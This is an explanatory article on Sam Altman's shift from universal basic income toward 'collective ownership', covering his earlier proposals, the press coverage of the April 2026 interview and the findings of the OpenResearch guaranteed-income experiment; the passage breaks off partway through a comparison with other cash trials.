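# Sam Altman's change of view on universal basic income

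## What did Altman say about universal basic income?

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has been publicly interested in the idea since 2016 and helped pay for a large American experiment with monthly cash payments. In an interview published on 29 April 2026, he said he believed in UBI less than he used to and was now more interested in "collective ownership", which might be "in compute or in equities or something else".

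Altman's remark was short and included no plan. It drew attention because his company, OpenAI, sells a technology that many people expect to replace paid work, and basic income was the remedy the public most associated with him.

### The terms

The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines basic income as cash paid periodically to every individual, without conditions. A country that paid every adult $500 a month, regardless of income or employment, would have a basic income. The definition doesn't specify an amount, but Altman's early post *Basic Income* (2016), which called for researchers to study the subject, described it as "giving people enough money to live on with no strings attached".

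A guaranteed income is narrower than a UBI because it gives regular cash, without work conditions, only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. Stockton, California, ran one that gave 125 residents $500 a month. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks discusses it alongside the Canadian proposal for a payment that shrinks as the recipient's other income rises. Most trials that newspapers call UBI trials, including the one Altman backed, are trials of guaranteed income.

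Altman blurred the distinctions between several terms related to ownership. Equity means ownership shares in a company, which may carry votes and a claim on profits. A person with one of a company's thousand shares owns a thousandth of it. A dividend is a payment to owners out of profits or a fund's returns, so if that company distributes $50,000, the owner of that share receives $50. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, such as an hour on a specialised chip in a data centre. A person could in principle use that hour, sell it or give it away.

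Income from labour is what people earn by working, such as a nurse's salary. Income from capital is what they receive because they own something, such as the rent on a flat or the $50 dividend. Most people of working age live mainly on wages.

### Why AI companies discuss income at all

AI developers are trying to build systems that can do work that people are now paid to do. If they succeed, some of the money now spent on wages will go to the owners of the systems and the data centres, and people who own little will have less to live on. Altman made this point in March 2026 at an infrastructure conference in Washington. He said that capitalism had relied on something like a balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that does most AI computing. He also said that he did not think anyone knew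 what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*).

Other heads of AI companies have also discussed income support. Knight quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as writing that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a UBI. Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI, predicts a "universal high income".

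Companies also have less selfless reasons to be interested in basic income, because they need customers with money to spend and a public that tolerates them. Altman told the same Washington audience that data centres were being blamed for higher electricity prices and AI for almost every round of layoffs, whether or not the blame was deserved. Bonnie Watson Coleman, a member of Congress who has introduced basic-income legislation, said of the industry's motives, in a remark quoted by Weeks, "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." Both explanations can be true, since an executive can sincerely expect mass displacement of workers and also want a good answer ready when voters ask about it.

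### The interview

Altman co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, from 2014 to 2019. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, is chief executive of The Atlantic magazine and a former editor-in-chief of Wired.

Thompson also negotiated a partnership between The Atlantic and OpenAI, according to the description of TechStuff's *How to be a (Rational!) Techno-Enthusiast w/ Nicholas Thompson* (2025). OpenAI announced that the deal would give The Atlantic's product team "privileged access" to its technology, and that the magazine would help shape how news appears in ChatGPT. Nieman Lab reported that Damon Beres, the senior editor in charge of technology coverage, called the deal "a devil's bargain", and that the staff union objected to its lack of transparency. The interview was an episode of The Atlantic's *The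 Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast series that Thompson hosts and that appears in the sponsored section of the magazine's website. None of this casts doubt on the quotations, but the episode was a conversation between business partners rather than a cross-examination.

The Atlantic's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next* (2026) lasts 53 minutes and covers open-source models, young people's dislike of AI and the future of publishing. Its chapter list includes a section titled "Will AI make the wealth gap worse?", which starts at 24:04 and lasts just under three minutes. Altman almost certainly made his remarks on basic income there.

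Altman said that he no longer believed in universal basic income "as much as I once did". He called a fixed cash payment "useful and maybe a good idea in some ways", but said it would not provide what people were going to need in "this next phase", as quoted in JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. He tied that phase to a shift in the balance between labour and capital. He said he could get really excited only about a future in which "everybody's got to participate in the upside".

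Altman's argument depends on the payment being fixed. If an economy produces $80,000 per person a year and pays everyone $12,000, the payment is worth 15 per cent of average output. If AI then doubles output and the payment doesn't change, it is worth only 7.5 per cent, and the gain has gone to someone else. A person whose income was a set share of output would have kept pace. That seems to be what Altman meant by participating in the upside, and a flat sum's failure to provide it is a real weakness.

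Altman's complaint, as he worded it, applies only to a basic income that stays the same amount. The Basic Income Earth Network's definition doesn't require that. A legislature could raise the payment in line with national output, or a public fund could pay everyone an equal dividend each year, and either would still count as a basic income.

Altman also worried about access to AI. If it stayed "limited and hard to use", he said, "existing rich people are going to bid up the price", and society would grow more stratified. He had made this argument at greater length three weeks earlier, on 6 April, at an online event published as OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). (The transcript mixes up its speakers, but the order of the questions suggests that Altman is speaking here.) He argued, roughly, that as AI becomes cheaper and more capable, demand for it has no obvious limit.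 If the supply of data centres falls behind, the richest people and companies outbid everyone else, and compute ends up in few hands. His remedy was to build as much as possible, which he called "a very egalitarian initiative".

That argument supports building more data centres. It does not by itself favour ownership over cash, because if compute became as cheap as Altman would like, people could buy it out of a monthly payment. The argument counts against a fixed payment only if compute stays scarce and its price rises, so that the same money buys less every year. Altman told the April audience that he doubted OpenAI would ever escape its compute shortage, which makes his position more coherent than it appears in the short version from the interview.

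### How far he went

At the April event, the moderator asked Altman, by name, how people might share in the gains from AI. He said that giving people a lot of compute was "way better" than a "monthly stipend", because people know what they need and are creative about how they use things. This is an odd reason to prefer compute, since it is the usual argument for cash, which people can use for any purpose. He also said that governments would probably have to find a way to tax the intellectual work that AI does, instead of taxing human income in the traditional way, and would need new kinds of unemployment and transition support. After these, he said, society would "eventually" have to think about ownership. He called the form of the change "a very open question" and allowed that perhaps no change would be necessary.

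Altman had already publicly expressed a preference for something other than a monthly payment before his interview with Thompson. In that interview, he also admitted that his belief in UBI had weakened. He was not alone in his thinking about labour and capital. In an interview with the news site Axios that Fortune (2026) covered in early April, he attributed the warning that capital would have "way too much leverage" to an unnamed "senior Republican".

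Altman's remarks amount to lower confidence in UBI, not a rejection of it. A person who thinks a policy is useful but inadequate might still vote for it. Altman said cash payments would not be enough and that he found another approach more interesting, but he did not say that governments shouldn't make the payments or that the payments do harm.

He said very little about that other approach and named no scheme, amount or source of money. "Collective ownership" could mean shares in each citizen's own name, which they could sell, or a public fund that nobody can cash in. The cost would fall on quite different people depending on whether companies handed over the shares or the state bought them with tax revenue. It also matters whether people own equities or compute, because a share can pay its owner even if they never use AI, while computing time is worth something only to people who can use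 it or find a buyer. Altman's phrase "or something else" allows for other possibilities too.

### How the press reported it

Business Insider reported the remarks on 30 April, the day after the episode came out, and other outlets repeated them through May. Several of the retellings are less careful than the original.

The bluntest version of Altman's statement spread through a forum post preserved in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. The post's heading left out the last six words of his sentence, "as much as I once did", and so implied that he had stopped believing in universal basic income, when he had said only that he believed in it less. The full sentence appeared directly below the heading. The post received about 1,700 points and more than 400 comments.

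The financial news site Benzinga did better because its headline, which ran on 8 May in Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026), kept the concession that cash is useful. However, the copy at JBizNews describes the cash experiment as a "$14 million study", when Altman himself contributed $14 million of a total of about $60 million. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, gave the larger figure and correctly noted that Altman had not abandoned basic income altogether. But it confused the dates, placing the interview on 30 April and Business Insider's report on 6 May. Its machine-assisted English also describes Altman as believing in UBI less "strongly" than before, which is close to what he said but is not a quotation.

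Commentators tended to present Altman's alternative as more definite than he had. Weeks called collective ownership his "new proposal" and within a few lines went from his loose phrase to OpenAI's proposals. Knight, writing in July, misdated the interview to May and stated that Altman advocates "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds in place of fixed payments alone. Altman did suggest universal basic compute, a slice of AI computing capacity for everyone, in 2024, and the public wealth fund comes from a policy paper that OpenAI released on the day of the April event. But he didn't commit himself to either idea in the interview with Thompson.

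## What had he proposed before, and how much has he changed?

Since 2017, Altman has wanted to make every American some kind of owner, so the collective ownership he favoured in April 2026 was an old idea of his. His enthusiasm for basic income had been cooling for about two years before he talked to Thompson. His plan for paying has faded most. In 2021 he wanted a law requiring large companies to hand over 2.5 per cent of their value every year, but in the Thompson interview he named neither a rate nor a payer.

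### A floor, and then a share

When Altman advertised for a basic income researcher in January 2016, he wrote that he was "fairly confident" of seeing some version of the policy at a national scale, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great new wealth. He also gave a reason unrelated to technology, that it is "impossible to truly have equality of opportunity without some version of guaranteed income". If that is right, it holds even in an economy with plenty of jobs, and ownership could replace a basic income only if it paid enough, and steadily enough, to live on.

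The post was still a call for research, and Altman listed things he didn't know, such as whether people would sit around playing video games and whether they would create more value than they received. In May of that year, Altman and two colleagues described basic income in the post *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) as a floor above which people could earn as much as they wanted. They admitted that they did not yet know how to pay for it, but they expected technology to help by making resources abundant and the cost of living much lower.

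By late 2017 Altman had a different design. On 27 November, the date Quartz gives, he asked for feedback on a short proposal, *American Equity*, which suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. He compared this to the joint-stock company, which had aligned large numbers of people behind a common goal, and to the Homestead Acts, under which the United States gave farmland to settlers. He argued that people needed money to build wealth now, as they had needed farmland in the nineteenth century.

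He proposed to start with a few hundred dollars per citizen per year and raise the total to 10 to 20 per cent of GDP when GDP per head had doubled. American output per head was then about $60,000, so 10 to 20 per cent of the doubled figure would be $12,000 to $24,000 per resident. Adult citizens would get more than that, because children and foreigners would not receive any of the money. In a footnote, he suggested funding the payments by taxing capital at the same rates as labour and eventually replacing some existing aid programmes.

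This plan gave people little real ownership. A claim on GDP carries no vote and no title to any asset, and the government would have to raise the money in taxes and pay it out again. The plan was therefore a basic income for adults that grows with the economy. In 2026 Altman complained that a fixed payment leaves people out of the upside, but more than eight years earlier he had proposed a cash payment that solved this problem. Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley* treated him as a basic income advocate who had some doubt about whether people would keep working.

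He saw no conflict between the two ideas at the time. In January 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2019) whether a basic income would turn voters against immigrants. Altman said this was the objection he had most sympathy for, since he thought more high-skill immigration was one of the most important policies the country could adopt. In his most enthusiastic endorsement of UBI, he said he would accept that risk because the positives were "so high" and, as a matter of social justice, it was "so obviously the right thing to do".

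### The American Equity Fund

Altman made his fullest proposal on 16 March 2021, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He imagined the prices of housing, education, food and much else halving every two years, much as the price of computing power long had, a trend known as Moore's law. He expected AI to shift "even more power" from labour to capital. Income taxes would then work badly, because less of the economy's value would pass through wages. He wanted to tax companies and land, which he thought would hold most of the wealth, and use the proceeds to make everyone an owner.

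The American Equity Fund would work like this:

1. Every company above a certain valuation, for which he gave no figure, would transfer shares worth 2.5 per cent of its market value to the fund each year.
2. Every private landowner would pay the fund 2.5 per cent of the land's value each year, in dollars.
3. The fund would distribute dollars and shares once a year to every citizen over 18.
4. Recipients could use the money however they liked, but could not sell, pledge or borrow against their future payments.

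A company could pay by issuing new shares instead of using cash. Suppose it has 1,000 shares and an investor owns 100 of them, or 10 per cent. If the company creates 25 more for the fund, the investor owns 100 out of 1,025, just under 9.8 per cent. If it issues shares at the same rate every year for ten years, the investor's stake falls to about 7.8 per cent. The public's stake rises to about 22 per cent, if nobody has sold. Existing shareholders bear the whole cost each year.

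Under the land tax, a couple whose house stands on land worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 a year and, on Altman's estimate of the payout, receive $27,000 between them. A single adult would pay more in land tax than they received only if their land was worth more than $540,000.

Altman put that payout at about $13,500 per adult per year, a decade on. His assumptions lead to the figure as follows.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
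|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling over ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15 per cent fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5 per cent | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, with 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

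The exact result is $13,600, which he evidently rounded down. More than three-fifths of it would arrive as shares.

Without the assumed doubling of company and land values, the same calculation gives $6,800, about half the payment. Altman said that company values had doubled per decade on average over the past century, but he conceded that land would have to rise somewhat faster than it had historically. He also raised the estimate by counting the value of all companies, although he meant to exempt the smaller ones, and lowered it by dividing by all adults, although only citizens would qualify.

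The 15 per cent fall looks too small. Without the tax, a buyer who wants a 5 per cent return will pay $100,000 for a plot that earns $5,000 a year in rent. With a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of the price, the same buyer will pay only about $66,700, a third less, because the tax will take about $1,700 of the rent and leave about $3,300, which is 5 per cent of the lower price. Shares would lose value for a similar reason, since buyers would know that the company will dilute their shares every year. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700.

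Altman's timetable also contradicts his payment estimate. To soften the transition, he proposed that the full 2.5 per cent rate take effect only once GDP had grown by 50 per cent after the law passed. He noted that the economy had taken 13 years to grow that much by 2019. At that pace, the full rate would not apply within the decade his estimate covers, so the payment would be smaller than the $13,500 he wrote that people would get even if AI did not accelerate growth. To reach the full rate in ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 4.1 per cent a year, against about 3.2 per cent over the 13 years he cited.

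He argued that $13,500 would buy much more in the 2030s than in 2021, because technology would cut the cost of goods and services. Consumer prices have risen since then. If they rose by 2 per cent a year for the decade, $13,500 would buy what about $11,000 bought in 2021.

These problems don't rule out the proposal. A fund that paid $7,000 or $10,000 a year would still transform the finances of poor households, and Altman offered the plan only "in the spirit of a conversation starter". He also acknowledged that companies might move abroad to avoid the tax, and proposed a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. Because companies might also stay private to avoid it, he would let private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue accumulate the tax they owed in shares for a limited time, and let those that stayed private for long pay it in cash. Voters might keep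 raising the rate, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit it. He offered no remedy for companies' incentive to return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, which he called a larger problem than offshoring.

The next year, William Gale, a tax expert at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, discussed the plan at a public event, published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner, but he was concerned about administration. If the government taxed companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht doesn't compound in value, so it mattered less if one escaped the tax. He thought a wealth tax on individuals would be great but too hard to run, whereas a listed company has a share price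 that anyone can look up. This answers Gale's concern for listed companies, but not for private firms or land, whose value somebody has to estimate.

Altman never used the term "basic income" in the 2021 essay, but the fund he proposed came very close to one. It would have given every adult citizen an unconditional payment that included both cash, about $5,100, and shares. He proposed no ban on selling the shares once people had received them, so anyone who wanted a monthly income could have sold them to get one.

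### Cooling on the cheque

At the 2022 seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind asked how a society holds together when many people no longer contribute to it through work. Altman shared the worry and called universal basic income "only half the solution", saying the other half was something like "universal basic meaning". This worry applies to shares as much as to cash, since a person can feel as useless living on dividends as on a monthly payment. He also warned GovAI's audience that his predictions about technology might be better than average but those about economics and policy were "probably bad".

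In May 2024 Altman questioned the policy itself on All-In, a podcast hosted by investors. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he first said that he had never much liked the government's programmes for poor people, and that he believed people would make good decisions if someone just gave them money. He then wondered whether there were better things to do than "the traditional conceptualization of UBI", and suggested giving everyone a share of computing capacity instead. The reason he gave was the way AI was developing. His hosts expected the results of the cash experiment soon, so he raised these doubts before the findings were public. As the study's founder he may have known more than the public did, but he did not cite the findings as a reason.

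He went further in July 2025 on episode *#599* of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend. Von asked how people would survive if a few companies owned the AI and everyone else just used it. Altman described two possible futures. In one, everybody has free access to a very capable model and gets richer by using it, so it doesn't matter who owns the computers. In the other, AI systems make the important discoveries and most of the value goes to the owners of the computing clusters. He thought society would then quickly demand a new way to share that value.

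He wanted people to have ownership in this second future. He told Von that he "used to be really excited" about things like UBI and was still "kind of excited". But he thought people needed agency, a voice in where things went, and that an equal dividend from machines that did everything would not feel good or be good for them. Rather than just a monthly cheque, he would want an ownership share in whatever the AI created, so that he was taking part in something whose value compounds. He called this "universal basic wealth", then said he didn't like the word "basic" either, because he wanted extreme wealth for everybody.

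Nine months later he told Thompson much the same thing. The phrase "as much as I once did" was slightly less enthusiastic than the earlier "still am kind of excited", but by the summer of 2025 he already disliked the idea of giving people cash alone and preferred to give them a stake in the upside.

The appeal to agency was the newer part of Altman's argument. In 2016 he and his colleagues hoped that basic income would promote freedom, and in 2021 he expected the fund's yearly dividend to give people more autonomy and self-determination. By 2025 he thought a dividend alone would leave them without a say. He offered no evidence for the change, and experience with earlier technologies doesn't obviously settle which view is right.

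### World

Altman also pursued basic income without government. In 2019 he told Cowen that he did not expect countries to adopt UBI soon, but could imagine a cryptocurrency that gave every person on Earth a coin and redistributed wealth outside any government's control. He and Alex Blania then founded Worldcoin, now called World, on a similar idea. People who have an iris scanned by a device called the Orb receive a World ID, which lets them show online that they are a real and unique person. Where the law allows, they also receive some of the project's currency. Without such a check, one person could collect a universal payment many times.

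Altman tied Worldcoin to basic income more than once. Fortune (2021) reported that it drew on the concepts of UBI and global wealth redistribution, and Basic Income Today's *Sam Altman’s ‘Worldcoin’ Wants to Give Everyone Crypto UBI* quotes him telling Bloomberg that he was interested in both. In their more guarded launch letter, *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) hoped that the network would "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI", the last in a list of ambitions. They did not explain how money from AI would reach the network, and until it does, the coins are worth only what other people will pay for them.

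Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a critical account, describes how the founders first emphasized redistributing wealth, then recruiting cryptocurrency users, and then telling humans from AI. That last aim has become the business, and Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the proceeds will help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

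### How large is the change?

Altman's view on ownership has hardly changed. In 2017 he wanted citizens to hold something like a share in America, in 2021 he wanted them to hold actual company shares, and at the 2022 seminar he summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner". The reason he gave in 2026, that the balance between labour and capital was shifting, also appears in the opening paragraph of the 2021 essay. In *American Equity*, he had already warned that automation would by default concentrate wealth, and therefore power, in very few hands. He already held this argument in 2019, so it can't explain why he believes in basic income less now than he did then.

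Altman's support for cash payments has weakened, but he has rejected less than it sounds. He has not proposed a fixed payment since at least 2016, and both of his detailed plans would have paid people more as the country grew richer. He is no longer convinced that regular payments are the main thing people will need. He used to treat regular payments and an ownership stake as parts of one policy, but in 2025 he began to present them as alternatives.

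Altman's early posts proposed a floor, enough money to meet basic needs whatever happened. Replacing the cheque with a stake would remove that floor, because a stake's value can fall, and it may fall in the same recession that costs its owner a job. In the 2021 essay he still promised "a floor for everyone" and dealt with bad years in a parenthesis about economic cycles. In the Von interview he talked about wealth that compounds and did not say what would happen to people when it shrank.

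Altman's position on a compulsory tax has softened the most. In 2021 he specified the rate, the assets and the form of payment, and a year later he defended the scheme to a tax economist. Talking to Von, he imagined distributing 40 per cent of the world's AI output equally, but didn't say who would make the owners give it up. At the OpenAI event in April 2026 he still thought governments would probably have to tax the work AI does, but he gave no figure. The public wealth fund in OpenAI's paper of that month would get its initial money partly from AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). He has also discussed giving up a stake in OpenAI, according to Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*.

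A gift of shares or a contribution to start a fund can happen once, on terms the company negotiates. The 2021 tax would have fallen on every large company every year, whether or not its managers agreed. Altman wanted private companies to start owing shares once their revenue reached $1 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was far below that when he proposed the tax and is now far above it.

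## What did the cash experiment he helped fund find?

The experiment Altman helped fund gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They spent most of the money on everyday costs. Compared with people who received $50 a month, they worked a little less, had a little more leisure and were about as likely to start a business. They also felt less stressed than that group in the first year, but not afterwards. Nobody in the experiment received shares, so it could not test whether ownership serves people better than cash.

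### How the study worked

Altman's nonprofit laboratory, OpenResearch, led the research, and two local charities made the payments. OpenResearch raised about $60 million, including $14 million from Altman and $15 million from Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food*. The 19th (2024), a news site, reported that Altman and OpenAI together gave more than $24 million, which would make OpenAI's share about $10 million. It also reported that the laboratory runs independently of both.

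*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment's design and main results, which the team revised in January 2026. Two of the six authors work at OpenResearch and four at universities. They registered their planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

Participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago, some urban and some rural. Their household income in 2019 could not exceed three times the federal poverty line. The charities left out people in subsidised housing and people on federal disability benefits, because they might have lost that support if they took the cash. The average participant's household had three members and an income of about $29,900 a year, so an extra $1,000 a month raised that income by 40 per cent. About 58 per cent of participants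 had a job.

Chance decided who received the larger sum:

1. Most participants answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. From about 14,600 eligible applicants, the researchers drew 3,000 by lottery, with quotas for income and ethnicity.
2. All 3,000 began by receiving $50 a month, while the researchers surveyed them and saw who dropped out early.
3. A second lottery, in late 2020, gave each person a one-in-three chance of moving up to $1,000. The other 2,000 stayed on $50 and became the comparison group.
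4. Both groups received their payments from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions.

Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck therefore comes from the extra $950 a month. The $50 also gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch, and 96 per cent of participants completed the main survey interview after about 30 months. The researchers also used monthly online questionnaires, time diaries on a phone app, credit reports, blood samples and the wage records that employers file with the state.

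CBS News and The Decoder wrongly reported that 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month, when only 1,000 did. Paying 3,000 people that amount would have cost $108 million, far more than OpenResearch raised. The actual payments come to $36 million for the 1,000 recipients and $3.6 million for the comparison group, which fits the University of Toronto's figure of almost $40 million.

### Work and earnings

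The main estimates by Vivalt and colleagues are below. The last column gives the range in which the true effect probably lies (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors).

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
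| Participant's wages per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |
| Spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

The researchers think the household income figure is too large because it rests on a single question about total income, so they adjust it to a fall of $3,200 a year. For the participant alone, their preferred estimate is a fall of $1,800 a year, or about 5 per cent. A recipient's household thus received $11,400 a year more in payments than a comparison household and earned about $3,200 less, leaving it about $8,200 ahead.

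"Fall" here means a fall relative to the comparison group. Low wages were rising fast in these years, and both groups earned more at the end than at the start.

These estimates are larger than the ones most newspapers reported. The original abstract of July 2024, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), put the drop in income at $1,500 and the drop in labour market participation at 2.0 percentage points. The estimated drop in employment still depends heavily on the data source. Participants' own answers show a drop of 2.3 points, while state wage records, which miss some contract and gig work, show 6.6. The 4.1 in the table combines the two. It is fairly safe to conclude that the cash reduced employment, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

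Most of the lost hours came from people who had no job, rather than from people who shortened their week. If 4 per cent of participants stop working a 40-hour week, average hours fall by 1.6, which is more than the 1.3 in the table. Some participants left their main job, and those between jobs stayed out of work for 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8. *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024), a report for NPR, describes a single father who asked his restaurant manager for shorter hours so that he could be with his four-year-old, but his case was not typical of how the hours were lost.

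Leisure took up more of the freed time than any other activity. Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and their measurements were precise enough to rule out even small increases.

The researchers asked employed participants 35 questions about pay, benefits, stability and daily life at work, and found no improvement, though supporters of basic income often hope that people with money to fall back on will hold out for better jobs. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower among recipients, and a gain of more than 58 cents is unlikely. The Benzinga story that JBizNews reprinted, however, said that many recipients used the money to make better career decisions, and quoted one who took a pay cut for a job with better prospects. Ludden described a woman who did the same and later earned close to $100,000, but noted that such gains were rare.

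In 2016, Altman asked whether people would create new things. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to have an idea for a business. The estimated effect on starting one was close to zero, but it was growing by the third year, and an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible. The businesses were small. One participant printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for a block of flats.

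The averages may hide a difference between age groups. Recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 fewer hours a week but spent 1.08 more hours in higher education, according to *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports income programmes. Among those aged 30 and over, the researchers detected no effect on employment. If the pattern is real, more than half of the younger group's lost working time went into study. But it is one of many subgroup comparisons, some of which will look striking by chance, and Vivalt and colleagues call it only suggestive.

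In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues reported larger drops in work and income in Texas than in Illinois. Texas had lower living costs, fewer other benefits and faster job growth, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

### Where the money went

Recipients received $950 a month more than the comparison group but reported only $284 of extra spending in surveys. This included $67 on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport, according to The 19th. The largest percentage rise, about 12 per cent, was in a mixed category that includes gifts and loans to relatives. Lower household earnings account for about another $267, which leaves about $400 unexplained.

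Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients' assets grew modestly but their debts grew by about as much. Their net worth therefore hardly changed, so savings do not explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that people forget or leave out much of their spending when they answer surveys. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of each extra dollar. Together with the 28 cents that households gave up by earning less, this accounts for nearly the whole dollar.

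Credit scores improved, but recipients were no less likely to fall behind on debts or go bankrupt. Over three years, each recipient received $34,200 more than a member of the comparison group but was, on average, no wealthier. Recipients treated the money as income to live on. In the model economists usually apply to lottery winners, people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives, so recipients would have saved about 90 per cent of the money.

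Some recipients used the money to move. In the September 2025 figures from Vivalt and colleagues, about 43 per cent of the comparison group changed homes, and the rate was 4.1 percentage points higher among recipients. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, told Ludden that many people who had been sharing with others could now afford their own place. Most moves were within the same area, and recipients did not end up in noticeably better labour markets.

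### Health and well-being

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest benefits came in the first year, when recipients had much less stress and psychological distress and were much better able to afford food. By the second year, their mental health was no better than the comparison group's, and by the end, neither was their food security. Over the whole period, the researchers could rule out a gain in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. A gain that size would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about one place.

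Physical health did not improve, either in participants' own reports or in blood tests for diabetes risk and cholesterol. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more, which might help them later. Too few people died to show whether the payments affected mortality, and the results are compatible with anything up to a 79 per cent reduction. A newer abstract by Miller and colleagues reports that the payments had no effect on the health of children in the household.

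Life satisfaction rose and fell in the same way. People may have grown used to the money. Or an extra $1,000 may have been worth more than usual in the first year of payments, which began in November 2020, because of the pandemic and high unemployment. Everyone started in the same month, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers told Ludden they were not sure why the gains faded. A permanent income would disappoint if its benefits fade as people get used to it, but if cash helps most when work is scarce, it would be most valuable in the future Altman expects.

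### Results since 2024

In July 2025 OpenResearch announced "clear improvements in parenting quality", based on parents spending more on their children and supervising them more closely. But in their January 2026 paper, the researchers, Vivalt and colleagues, described the effects on children and parenting as limited. Recipients reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching the children more closely, and the children did not do substantially better in education.

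The same paper includes some early data from after the payments ended. Recipients had begun looking for work more actively in the final year. After the last payment, the gaps in employment and earnings in the state records shrank and were no longer distinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring about lasting harm, but the estimates are imprecise.

Bartik, Broockman and colleagues planned a follow-up covering November 2023 to March 2026, which should give a fuller answer. It might show whether studying eventually raised the younger recipients' pay, or whether time out of work lowered it. The follow-up surveys were shorter and only online, so the findings will depend more on wage and credit records.

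### Why other trials differ

Many American trials have reported that cash does not reduce work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials with published results on employment, and in these the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, published in September 2026 by Economic Security Project, a group that campaigns for cash programmes, went further. It reviewed more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment.

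That second review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, which is risky for a period when the whole job market was recovering. In the OpenResearch study, the share of recipients with a job rose from 58 per cent at the start to an average of about 72 per cent in later surveys. In the comparison group, which received $50 a month, it rose from 59 to 74 per cent. Anyone who had followed only the recipients might have credited the cash with the increase, but the cash had made the increase slightly smaller.

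The average across the 30 randomised trials deserves more weight, but most of them gave people less money in total than OpenResearch did. The 122 pilots paid out $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each, a third of what an OpenResearch recipient got. Many were also small. A trial that pays 100 people and follows 100 others could easily be wrong about employment by 14 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 3 for the OpenResearch study. Averaging many trials removes much of this chance error, but it wouldn't correct the results if, for example, people in the comparison groups stopped answering surveys once they found jobs.

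Three larger trials make the comparison more concrete:

- Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers in four cities $333 a month from soon after a birth, and gave 600 others $20. The payments were due to last six years. Its researchers detected no effect on the mothers' employment, but their estimates ranged from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 2.9, so it does not contradict the OpenResearch result. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, if the mothers spent the money as it arrived, they cut their earnings by a similar amount per dollar.
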